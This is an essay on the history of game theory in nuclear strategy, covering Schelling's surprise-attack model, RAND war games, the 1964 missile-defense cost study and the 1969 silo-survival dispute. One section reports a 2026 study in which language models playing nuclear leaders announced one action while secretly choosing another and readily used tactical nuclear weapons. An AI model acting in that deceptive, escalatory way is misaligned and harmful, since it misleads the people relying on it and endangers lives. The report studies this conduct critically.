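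Dalkey's own example depended on a guess of this kind. In a simple game, each side can aim mainly at the other's weapons or at its cities, and they end up destroying each other. Dalkey then assumed that each side becomes more concerned about further damage as its losses approach a catastrophic level. The game then had a stable solution in which each side aims 37.5 percent of its force at the other's weapons and neither suffers catastrophic damage. He added that it would take a great deal of study to find out whether such critical levels and growing concern were real.

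Tactical air war was a more promising subject because the analysts could define the choices clearly. *A Game-Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (1959) models a war in which each side divides its aircraft at every strike among attacking the enemy air force, defending against it and supporting ground troops. Berkovitz and Dresher solved a simplified version, and O'Neill credits them with stimulating later research. A computer program called TAC CONTENDER was supposed to find the best strategy for a more realistic war, but in 1973 another researcher produced a counterexample. Critics could find this mathematical error without a war, but they could not check in the same way whether the program described a real air campaign.

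In 1990, O'Neill still found few recorded policy decisions that game theory had influenced. The main exception was a 1964 study of missile defense. He partly blamed institutions, because the theory could affect policy only if someone in the right position used it. Even a well-placed general could not have used the duel models without accuracy curves, which nobody seems to have measured.

The mathematics lasted much better. Work on pursuing atomic bombers began the field of differential games, in which players continuously make choices such as how to steer. By 1988 a bibliography of pursuit games listed hundreds of articles. O'Reilly's *Duels (Optional)*, an extract from a game theory textbook, applies duels to auctions and to companies fighting over a third company. RAND reissued Melvin Dresher's 1961 textbook, *Games of Strategy*, for its sixtieth anniversary. Military researchers have also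 returned to the original question. *Games of timing with detection uncertainty and numerical estimates* (Bednarz, Muench and colleagues, 2019), written for a conference volume on unmanned vehicles, studies timing games in which players are uncertain about detection.

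## Game-theoretic models of nuclear deterrence

Two nuclear powers may both want to avoid a fight, unlike the crews in a duel between a fighter and a bomber. Each may still attack because it fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war in this way.

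Schelling (1980) introduces the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a story in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot, and so on.

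### The threshold for striking first

Suppose each government puts a cost on the four things that can happen to it. The numbers are invented.

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 0 | 100 |
| This side attacks | 20 | 60 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither would attack if it were sure the other wouldn't. But suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that the other will attack. Its expected loss is then 100*p* if it waits and 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 40*p*, if it attacks. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and attacking looks better when *p* is higher.

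If striking first costs 50 instead of 20, attacking costs 50 + 10*p* on average and the threshold rises to about 0.56. The cost might rise because the other side has put its missiles underground, so that more survive to retaliate. A government can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy, because the enemy has less reason to fear a first strike and so less reason to launch one. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, where if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

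Schelling assumed that each side has some chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, through madness, a mistake or an accident, and that both sides know these chances. He expected each side to fear such an attack from the other, then to fear that the other might attack because it had the same fear, with each round of fear adding to the danger.

In this model, if each side has a 30 percent chance of attacking by mistake, the expected loss is 30 from waiting and 32 from attacking, so neither attacks on purpose. Both can work this out, so neither has reason to fear more than the original 30 percent chance. If one side's chance rises to 35 percent, the other side's expected loss is 35 from waiting and 34 from attacking, so it attacks. The first side can foresee this and attacks too. War becomes certain, even if the other side had no chance of attacking by mistake.

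The threshold applies to the total chance of a mistaken attack over the whole crisis. If a side has a 10 percent chance of attacking by mistake on each occasion, the total is 27 percent after three occasions and 34 percent after four, which is just over the threshold.

These results depend on Schelling's assumption that two governments that both see peace as the best outcome will choose it, which he considered a fairly modest demand on their rationality. But mutual attack is also stable in the table, because a government that is sure the other will attack loses 60 if it attacks and 100 if it waits. Political scientists later named this kind of game the Stag Hunt. According to O'Neill, most game theorists had never heard the name or thought the game trivial, but some have since argued that players cannot count on reaching the outcome that is best for both. If they are right, two governments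 could end up at war even when the chance of a mistake is well below one third.

### When fear does feed on itself

Fear can build up gradually if it changes how likely each side is to attack by mistake. Schelling's example is a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. The other government sees the increased danger and does the same.

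Suppose each government starts with a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds to that half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. Each moves to 7.5 percent, then to 8.75, and eventually settles at 10, so fear of the other has doubled the risk. If each adds 0.8 of a point instead, they settle at 25 percent. If each adds a full point, the risk keeps climbing until war is certain.

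Both governments would be better off if both demanded stronger evidence of an attack, but each does better individually by staying alert. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to demand stronger evidence would be hard to verify because it concerns how officers will read a radar screen in an emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer country might pay to improve the other's warning system, but cautioned that some improvements would lead governments to accept more false alarms.

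Schelling also saw a use for the danger of accidental war. A government's threat to destroy both countries over a small dispute is hard to believe, but it can believably take a step that might escalate beyond its control. In its purest form, the threat is a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day until the enemy gives in, and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. With a 1 percent chance each day, the chance of war within 30 days is 26 percent. Schelling argued that limited wars and nuclear alerts work similarly, except that nobody knows the odds. He added that getting through one such crisis, like surviving one round of Russian roulette, is little evidence that it was safe.

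### Where the numbers could come from

Daniel Ellsberg, another economist at RAND, used almost the same model to compare military policies. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". In his version, a government that strikes first suffers the same loss whether or not the other side is attacking too. With the numbers in the table, it should attack once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 percent. The threshold in Schelling's version is 33 percent, so a small difference in the model's setup changes the threshold a good deal.

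Ellsberg applied his version to a proposal to put American missiles at exposed sites in Europe. The missiles would slightly increase the Soviet Union's losses if it struck first, but they would be easy to destroy in a surprise attack and very damaging if the United States struck first. If, for example, they raised the Soviet loss from 20 to 22 for striking first and from 100 to 150 for being struck, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 20 percent to about 15. A weaker suspicion of an American attack would then be enough to make a Soviet one look sensible. Ellsberg preferred submarines and other weapons that would survive an attack without adding much to an American first strike.

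Schelling's version can give the opposite answer about the missiles because it also includes the loss from a mutual attack. If the missiles raise that loss by 50 as well, from 60 to 110, the threshold rises slightly, from 33 to 35 percent. Ellsberg's advice was sensible, but his argument about the missiles depends on the loss from a mutual attack, which his version leaves out.

Analysts could estimate part of these losses, such as how many people a given attack would kill. But the numbers also have to reflect which gambles a government would accept. Assigning a loss of 100 to being struck and 20 to striking first implies that Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first for certain and accepting a 20 percent chance of being struck, and nobody could ask them whether that was true. Ellsberg acknowledged that such estimates were rough and disputed, but argued that people who recommended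 military policies were making them anyway, usually for only one or two of the outcomes.

According to O'Neill, in 1959 Herbert Goldhamer, Andrew Marshall and Nathan Leites polled fellow strategists at RAND for estimates of how Soviet leaders would value various outcomes of a nuclear war. They then laid out the possible stages of a war as a branching tree. They could not calculate either side's best strategy because they left out several payoffs and probabilities, including the payoff for an American surrender. O'Neill nonetheless considers their study probably the most influential of its kind about a specific military situation.

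A poll like this measures what American analysts believed about Soviet leaders. The analysts worked in the same organization and probably read much the same intelligence, so their agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right. Disagreement might have been more useful, because it would have suggested a range of values for a sensitivity test.

In the example, the threshold is 11 percent if the loss from striking first is 5, and 56 percent if it is 50. A president could not use so wide a range to judge how much fear is dangerous. But if both governments put the chance of an attack at 2 percent, neither has reason to strike at any value in the range. Increasing the loss from a first strike also raises the threshold throughout the range, provided that the other losses stay the same and that being surprised is worse than a mutual attack.

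### Rapoport and Green

Anatol Rapoport, himself a game theorist, attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). According to O'Neill, he thought that the existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect to solve nuclear dilemmas by reasoning alone, but he did not claim that the strategists had worked out their policies with game theory. On this view, game theory could lend authority to nuclear strategy even if no strategist ever solved a game.

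Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists presented political and moral choices as technical ones. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, traces this tendency through Schelling's work as it moves from academic theory to practical policy. According to the essay, Schelling disdained alternatives such as complete disarmament by his later books. The essay quotes his remark that his pure theory came almost entirely from an interest in applied problems.

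This criticism applies to the surprise-attack model in one respect. The model lets a government only wait or attack, so it cannot show that keeping nuclear weapons is better than giving them up. Anyone who cites it to support a particular nuclear force has already decided that there should be one. But Schelling used the model to argue for cooperation with the Soviet Union, including agreements that would make surprise attacks harder for both sides.

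The threat of accidental war is easier to criticize. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006) lists four common criticisms of Schelling, including that he cared more about making threats effective than about keeping the risk low. The roulette box shows why critics thought so. Its arithmetic is correct, but a government that uses such a threat has to judge whether the prize is worth a 26 percent chance of nuclear war, and the model takes that judgment as given.

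### How much strategists used game theory

Many historians and political scientists have written that game theory shaped nuclear strategy in the 1950s. O'Neill looked up the works they cited and found almost no examples of a strategist deriving a conclusion from game theory. Some of the works were about war games played by people or military tactics. Others compared world politics to poker or chess without analyzing a game.

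Some analysts used tables of payoffs, but they assumed a probability that the enemy would attack instead of working it out from the enemy's own payoffs. They then calculated the best response, which mathematicians had been able to do for centuries. Ellsberg did this in his paper, where he wrote that he would not try to define a game. He also said that he was partly formalizing points Wohlstetter had argued in prose in "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Schelling's surprise-attack model is one of O'Neill's few exceptions, because each side's choice in it depends on what the other can be expected to choose.

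Other evidence supports O'Neill. A survey published in 1971 found only two mathematicians among 177 nuclear strategists outside government. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research center that worked on nuclear strategy, estimated in 1965 that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelves. He thought he could count on one hand the pages that discussed any idea from game theory. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* concludes that the earliest military applications, including Haywood's study of two wartime battles, had little or no impact on the field.

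The game of Chicken is the best-known supposed example. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, introduced the comparison with the arms race in 1957. The table of payoffs for the game appeared only in 1965, though writers often present it as a tool of early nuclear planners. Its author, Rapoport, was also a peace activist and had published a book against the strategists the year before. Schelling and others had discussed Russell's drivers before 1965, but without the table.

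O'Neill's finding makes it equally hard to blame game theory for nuclear policy and to credit it with preventing a war. It does not address Rapoport's complaint about the theory's prestige, because a count of models cannot show how much that prestige affected officials who never read one.

### Models that clarify without predicting

Ellsberg called his model "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could provide answers. An official considering the missiles in Europe could use it as a reminder to ask how an American attack would look from Moscow, as well as how much damage the missiles would add. If the answers conflict, the official has a reason to look more closely or to invent a better option.

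Researchers have also used formal models to give vague words a definite meaning. Strategists had long written about a country's "resolve" without defining it. O'Neill credits the political scientist Robert Powell with models that justify defining it as a particular ratio of a government's possible gains and losses. Researchers later wrote roughly three dozen quantitative papers on the dispute over whether missile defenses in space would make a first strike more tempting. Many of these papers did not use game theory, although the problem needed it, and O'Neill found fatal inconsistencies in their models that more theory would have helped prevent.

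*Explaining the Long Peace* argues that a bad study does not discredit game theory, any more than a collapsed bridge discredits engineering. The comparison is fair to the mathematics, but engineers find out when a bridge has collapsed, while no nuclear war has tested a deterrence model. Researchers have looked for substitute tests in games played by people, records of past crises and, recently, games played by AI.

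### Two political games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* uses RAND's archives to compare the two games. One group, made up of mathematicians, wanted a game with fixed rules that they could repeat to test strategies. Players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and go to war. A table fixed the damage from hydrogen bombs. A first attack, for example, could destroy 50 percent of a country's capital and 30 percent of its population.

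Players in the mathematicians' games used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union started by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries. The last round covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought this game ridiculous and made their own. Goldhamer, who later worked on the 1959 poll, helped design it. It had few formal rules and relied on the players' knowledge of each country's politics and history. No player ever used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison later recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

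*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. That explanation is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that nobody knows why the mathematicians' players were so ready to use the bomb. They may have been testing the limits of the rules. The two games also differed in their players, their rules and what each player could see, so a single comparison cannot isolate the effect of realism.

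Schelling had a similar experience in 1961, when he ran games about a crisis over Berlin for the Pentagon. The players included Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security advisor. According to Sent, Schelling wrote provocative scenarios but could not get a war started, and neither side would seriously consider using nuclear weapons.

These results make it hard to fill in a payoff table, because how much a player minds losing 30 percent of a population seems to depend on whether the loss feels like real deaths or lost points in a game. The mathematicians' players knew exactly how much a hydrogen bomb would destroy, and it did not deter them. But the games are weak evidence about Soviet leaders, since Americans played the Soviet side and had to guess how those leaders would behave.

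### Statistics on nuclear superiority

If a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, as Schelling suggested, the country with the larger arsenal might have an advantage. It would expect to suffer less in a war, so it could accept a higher chance of one. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested this in 2013 with 52 observations of pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get what it wanted.

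In the same year and journal, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reported nearly the opposite. They studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to give something up or change their behavior. States with nuclear weapons were no more successful than states without them, and having a larger arsenal than the target did not help either.

The studies reach different results partly because they measure different outcomes. Kroenig asked which side came out ahead in a crisis between two nuclear powers, and a country can come out ahead by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a target gave in to a demand, and in most of their cases at least one side had no nuclear weapons. So nuclear superiority might help a country resist a challenge without helping it make one.

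Neither set of cases is as large as it looks. Kroenig counts each crisis twice, once from each side, and the same few countries appear repeatedly. The United States usually had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, but it also had a larger economy and strong allies, and the cases vary too little to correct for these factors statistically. States also choose which crises to enter. If a weaker state gives way before a dispute becomes public, superiority has worked but no crisis is counted. If weaker states avoid only the disputes they would surely lose, the remaining crises will make superiority look less useful than it is.

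### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate as many crises as their budget allows. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that side.

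At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks, and two of them happened because the program made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne concludes that nuclear superiority is no use to a player whose opponents expect it to hold back. This is closer to Sechser and Fuhrmann's view than to Kroenig's, but four games are very little evidence. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne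 could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios.

The simulation shows how these models respond to these instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about how states behave. One scenario told the players that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited the line as an instruction to press its advantage. The models were also trained on text that includes a great deal of Cold War writing about escalation, so when their reasoning resembles Schelling's, they may be repeating him, which would not be independent support for his theory.

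Some direct evidence suggests that language models are poor substitutes for people here. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The players in Schelling's Berlin games and the social scientists' game at RAND were also far more cautious than Payne's models. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders. Payne also suggests that eighty years without a nuclear war may have been partly luck, in which case people are less restrained than they seem.

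Payne argues that such simulations could become a powerful tool once researchers have compared the models with human players. Researchers could give people and models the same scenarios, with and without a deadline, and see whether the deadline changes their behavior in the same way. If it does, the models would be useful for finding which details of a scenario matter, at least to the kind of people who take part in experiments. A head of government with real weapons might still behave differently from both the models and the participants.

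## The 1964 study of missile defense and damage limitation

Models of deterrence need numbers for how much each government fears each outcome, which nobody could measure. In 1964 a small group at the Pentagon, led by the Air Force officer Glenn Kent, studied nuclear war without using such numbers. The group asked how much the United States would have to spend to keep a given share of its people alive if the Soviet Union attacked its cities, and how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to cancel the gain. O'Neill considers this work the main exception to his finding that game theory rarely influenced policy.

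Kent had spent a year at Harvard, where he sat in on Schelling's courses and learned to ask which side in a conflict has the last move. In 1962 he went to work for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering. About a month later, the Army briefed Brown on Nike-X, a proposed system of nuclear-armed interceptors that would shoot down missiles close to their targets.

### The last move

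In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir he wrote at RAND, Kent (2008) says the Army had assumed that the Soviet Union would fire two missiles at each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that looked the same as a warhead on radar. The local battery would have forty interceptors, two for each of the twenty objects. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of hitting, each warhead had a 25 percent chance of getting through, and a targeted city had a 56 percent chance of escaping both.

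But if the Soviets fired a third missile, the battery would have nothing left to stop it. The Army's study in effect assumed that the United States could arrange its defenses after seeing the Soviet plan. In reality, Soviet planners could watch the Army build its batteries and then decide how many missiles to send and where. Brown told the Army that he could not use the study and told Kent to think the problem through.

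### Prim-Read theory

Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Telephone Laboratories had already written a paper on the subject. In their theory, the defender chooses how many warheads an attacker must use to be sure of destroying each city. That number should be proportional to the city's value, measured by its population or industry.

Suppose there are three cities worth 6, 3 and 1, and the defender has seven interceptors that never miss.

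| Worth of city | Interceptors | Warheads needed to destroy it | Worth destroyed per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first five warheads aimed at the largest city destroy nothing and the sixth destroys the city, so the return of 1 is an average over the whole attack on that city. No city is an especially good target, and an attacker with four warheads can destroy cities worth at most 4 in total. If the defender instead placed three interceptors at the largest city and two at each of the others, four warheads could destroy the largest city. If all seven interceptors protected the largest city, two warheads could destroy the other two cities.

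Any other placement of the seven interceptors leaves at least one city that the attacker can destroy with fewer warheads than the city's value. Destroying all three cities always takes ten warheads, seven to use up the interceptors and three to hit the cities. The cities' values also add up to ten, so if one city takes more warheads to destroy than its value, another must take fewer. The rule comes from game theory because the defender chooses the placement that does best against the attacker's best reply. Unlike the silent duel, this game doesn't require the defender to randomize.

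Real interceptors miss, so a battery also has to decide how many to fire at each warhead without knowing how many more will come. Prim and Read's rule covers this too. To charge a price of four with interceptors that hit half the time, the battery fires as follows:

1. It fires 2 interceptors at the first warhead, which then has a 1/4 chance of getting through.
2. It fires 1.59 at the second, which has a 1/3 chance.
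3. It fires 1 at the third, which has a 1/2 chance.
4. It has none left for the fourth, which gets through.

Each warhead has the same 1/4 chance of being the one that destroys the city. The second, for example, can destroy it only if the first has failed, which has a 3/4 chance, and then has a 1/3 chance of getting through, so its overall chance is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The battery needs 4.59 interceptors in total, compared with three perfect ones. In general, if the attacker must send *p* warheads to be sure of destroying the city, the battery needs −ln(*p*!)/ln(1 − *k*) interceptors, where *k* is each interceptor's chance of hitting. Since a battery cannot fire 1.59 interceptors at a warhead, later analysts adjusted the theory to use whole numbers. Decoys make a much bigger difference. If each warhead comes with nine decoys that the radar can't tell apart from it, the battery needs about 46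 interceptors.

### An attacker who knows the defenses

Kent's group used this rule in *Damage Limiting*, a report of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering that the group finished in January 1964. *Damage Limiting* assumed that the attacker knew everything about the defenses and could either attack the defended cities or avoid them.

This assumption had a large effect on the results. One plan in the report cost $15.1 billion, including $5.8 billion for fallout shelters and most of the rest for missile defenses for fifteen areas. If the Soviets attacked the most valuable targets first despite the defenses, the defenses could save up to 22 percent of the population beyond those the shelters saved. But up to 14 of those 22 percentage points, or about 29 million people, depended on the Soviets planning badly. A well-informed attacker would hit undefended cities until the defended ones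 offered an equally good return.

It was reasonable to assume that the Soviets would know where the batteries were, since large radars are hard to hide, but they might not know how many interceptors each battery had. The January report also acknowledged that they might be unwilling to leave the largest cities standing, and said the truth could lie between its two cases. Planning for a well-informed attacker is sensible when designing a defense that will work, but when deciding whether defense is worth attempting at all, the same assumption favors the conclusion that it isn't.

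### The cost of keeping people alive

The January report led Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to order a larger study. The armed services and the civil defense office supplied the details, and the group combined them in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 8 September 1964). The study compared fallout shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, antisubmarine forces, and American missiles that would destroy Soviet missiles before launch. For each level of survival, the group divided the money so that an extra dollar would increase survival by the same amount in any of these programs.

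The first measure was shelters. The country could build 240 million spaces for $5.2 billion, which would save 20 to 30 percent of the population across a very wide range of attacks. Saving additional people would cost more and more. The table shows the results against a Soviet force costing $37 billion, with deaths calculated from a projected population of 210 million.

| Population surviving | Deaths | American spending per Soviet dollar |
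|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 million | $0.40 |
| 60% | 84 million | $0.60 |
| 70% | 63 million | $0.80 |
| 80% | 42 million | $1.20 |
| 85% | about 32 million | $1.40 |

Kent's RAND memoir gives a total cost of $28 billion for 70 percent survival, including $12.8 billion for missile defense. If the Soviets doubled their force, the American cost of holding survival steady would roughly double, so the ratio of American to Soviet cost did not depend much on the size of the Soviet force. It depended more on the force's makeup, and across twelve possible Soviet forces it ranged from about 0.75 to 1.5 at 70 percent survival and from 1.2 to 2.2 at 85 percent.

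By these figures, defense was often cheaper than offense at 70 percent survival, so the September report concluded that the United States could limit damage "within reasonable costs". In his memoir, Kent recalled a much bleaker ratio of about 2 to 1 at 70 percent survival and probably 6 to 1 at 90 percent, and wrote that McNamara saw these revised figures. He attributed the lower published ratios to the use of the official exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar. But this explanation conflicts with the September report, which states that it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them.

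The difference may have more to do with who strikes first. In the report's main case, American missiles hit the Soviet missile sites before any missiles are launched from them, and only about 22 percent of the Soviet land-based missiles survive to be fired at American cities. If the Soviets fire at the cities first, the American missiles hit empty silos, and about another 14 percent of the American population, or 29 million people, die.

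Once a Soviet missile is in the air, only the defenses near the cities can stop it, and offense is then clearly cheaper than defense. By the report's figures, a reliable Soviet missile with a 4,000-pound payload cost about $22 million. Offsetting one more such missile with defenses near the cities cost about $38 million at 70 percent survival and $80 million at 80 percent. The defenses therefore cost 1.7 and 3.6 times as much as the missile, which is much closer to the ratios Kent remembered.

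The Soviets would have had the same problem if they had built a system like Nike-X. Shooting down each object would cost them about $2 million, and American missiles could carry five warheads for every thousand pounds of payload. So the Soviets would have to spend $10 million to stop each thousand pounds of added payload, which would cost the United States about $7 million.

### Why the chance of war did not matter

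The value of a defense normally depends on how likely a war is. Suppose a $10 billion defense would save 10 million lives in a war. If the chance of war is 10 percent, it saves a million lives on average, and if the chance is 1 percent, it saves 100,000. Officials had no good way to choose between those probabilities.

But suppose the Soviet Union can cancel the whole gain by spending $5 billion on more missiles, and does so. The defense then saves nobody, whether the chance of war is 10 percent or 1 percent, so an official can reject the defense without estimating that chance or knowing how Soviet leaders would feel about losing a city.

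The argument assumes that the Soviets would respond, which is a milder guess about their behavior than Wohlstetter's guess about how many deaths they would accept. It also assumes that they could outlast the United States in such a race. The September report cautioned that its ratios did not measure the strain on the two economies. A country twice as rich as its rival could keep up even if defense cost twice as much as offense.

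The argument fails if defense is cheaper than offense, as in the upper rows of the table. The United States could then pay to stay ahead, and officials would need to know how likely war was before deciding whether that was worth the cost. So the case against a large defense was strong for high levels of survival, or for a country that did not intend to strike first, but weak for a country that did intend to.

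### McNamara and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

According to Kent's RAND memoir, McNamara responded to the results by saying that the United States would probably not win this race and should avoid it. He said that even if 70 percent of the population survived, critics would point to the 60 million dead. He suggested negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defenses. Kent adds that guidance on limiting damage disappeared from the Pentagon's main planning memorandum that year.

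The change was probably slower than that. In early 1965, McNamara still told Congress that American nuclear forces had two main aims, limiting damage and being able to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation. By 1967 he was arguing publicly that the Soviets would cancel out any large missile defense by adding offensive weapons, but in the same speech he announced a smaller defense, mainly against China.

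The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. McNamara had left office four years earlier, and President Nixon's administration negotiated the treaty.

The evidence from 1964 shows that the January report reached McNamara and that he wanted more work of the same kind. Larger claims about its influence come from Kent and people close to him. Brown, who had assigned him the work, wrote in a foreword to Kent's memoir that the study's result became the criterion for American decisions on nuclear forces and arms negotiations. In the introduction, colleagues who helped with the book credit Kent with laying "the conceptual foundation for two-sided arms control". McNamara's 1967 argument was so similar to the study's that some influence is likely. It is much harder to tell whether the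 treaty would have been different without the study.

Factors other than cost ratios also mattered. The United States never built the full shelter program, although both reports found it the best use of the first $5 or $6 billion.

### Fire, decoys and changing costs

The casualty figures left out fire, a major cause of death. The January report counted blast and fallout but set aside what it called "measures of lower confidence", such as exploding weapons at high altitude to increase the effects of heat. Fires are hard to predict because they depend on the weather and on what there is to burn, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that they kill nobody.

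If blast kills people within five miles of an explosion and fire extends this to seven, the deadly area nearly doubles. Fallout shelters might not protect people from heat and smoke, so the shelter program would also save fewer lives than the reports claimed. Counting fire would lower the estimated number of survivors at every level of spending. It would probably strengthen the case against trying to win the race, because each warhead that got through would do more damage. The omission is more serious for anyone who treats 70 percent survival as a forecast.

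The costs were uncertain too. In a sensitivity test, the group doubled the cost of each main type of American force in turn. The total cost of saving the same number of people rose by no more than 25 percent, because planners could shift money to the other types. The result is therefore fairly robust to a mistake about the cost of any one type, but a change in technology could make a much larger difference.

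Decoys greatly increased the number of interceptors a defense needed. In an illustration in his memoir, Kent assumed that 200 million people were spread over 1,600 areas and that the defense would limit the Soviets to killing 100,000 people per missile on average. This took around 11,000 interceptors, because each Soviet missile carried nine decoys along with its warhead. With a radar that could pick out the warhead, about 1,100 would have been enough. The Soviets could then have replaced the decoys with real warheads, but those are heavier and cost more.

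Better radar could also give the defender the last move. In 1991 Kent considered a defense with 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting, against 1,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets. If the defenders could not tell where each warhead was going, they would save 14 percent of the targets' total value. If a forward radar showed them the destinations, they could protect the most valuable targets and save 32 percent. Kent advised that any agreement allowing the Soviets such a defense should forbid the radar.

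## The 1969 dispute over missile silo survival

The case against defending cities did not settle whether to defend missiles, because a city defense has to stop nearly every warhead, while a country may still be able to retaliate after losing most of its missiles. In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, which used much the same interceptors and radars as the planned defense against China, but mainly to protect America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which were in underground silos.

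Two expert witnesses gave the Senate very different estimates of how many Minuteman missiles would survive the worst Soviet attack that the Pentagon projected for the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had directed weapons evaluation at a defense research institute, opposed Safeguard and expected a quarter of the missiles to survive. Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, expected about 5 percent to survive.

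### The chance of destroying a silo

Warheads aimed at a silo land scattered around it. Analysts measure the scatter by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius within which half the warheads land. They also need the lethal radius, *R*, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. This depends on the warhead's yield and on the silo's hardness, meaning how much blast pressure it can withstand. If the misses follow a bell curve centered on the silo, one working warhead destroys it with probability

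1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

Suppose the Soviet Union fires one warhead at each of 1,000 silos and 80 percent of the warheads work. If *R* equals the CEP, a working warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its silo. Each silo then has a 40 percent chance of being destroyed, and 600 survive on average. If accuracy doubles, so that the CEP is half of *R*, a working warhead's chance of destroying its silo rises to 94 percent, and an average of 250 silos survive. Greater accuracy cannot bring the number below 200, because 200 of the warheads fail.

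Yield matters much less than accuracy. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful. In testimony that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter told senators that improving accuracy by slightly more than a factor of two had the same effect as a tenfold increase in yield.

### From 25 percent to 5

Wohlstetter and Rathjens compared notes on 22 April 1969, the day before Wohlstetter testified. Both had assumed 500 SS-9s, the largest Soviet missiles, each able to aim several warheads at different silos. They also agreed on the missiles' reliability and accuracy. So accuracy, the input that matters most in the formula, does not explain why their estimates of silo survival differed.

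By Wohlstetter's account, they differed on three other inputs:

- **Hardness:** Rathjens assumed that silos could withstand two thirds more pressure than officials estimated. Wohlstetter thought he had misread a Pentagon chart.
- **Warheads:** Rathjens gave each SS-9 four 1-megaton warheads. Wohlstetter gave it three of 5 megatons, as the secretary of defense had done in public.
- **Retargeting:** Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviets could detect many failures before launch or early in flight and send other missiles to the same silos. Rathjens assumed that they would fire without using this information.

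The table gives Wohlstetter's results as he changed these inputs.

| Assumptions about the attack | Minutemen surviving |
|---|---|
| Rathjens's assumptions | 25% |
| Three 5-megaton warheads per missile, official hardness, no retargeting | 16% |
| The same, with retargeting after failures before or during launch | 8 or 9% |
| The same, with retargeting after some later failures too | about 5% |
| As many 1-megaton warheads as intelligence thought an SS-9 could carry, no retargeting | about 7% |

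The first change, which combines hardness and yield, raises the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo from about 60 percent to nearly 99 percent. The reliability figure was secret, but assuming 80 percent roughly reproduces Rathjens's result. With two warheads per silo, each has a 48 percent chance of working and destroying it, so 27 percent of the silos survive. Using the official hardness alone would lower this to about 18 percent, so if Rathjens did misread the chart, the mistake was not trivial.

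Retargeting matters because failures are spread unevenly across the silos. At 80 percent reliability, the Soviets would have 1,200 working warheads out of 1,500, more than enough for 1,000 silos. But if they could not tell which would fail, they would have to send two warheads to 500 silos and one to each of the rest. About 120 silos would then receive no working warhead, while many others received two. Sending replacements for the known failures would destroy most of those 120 silos.

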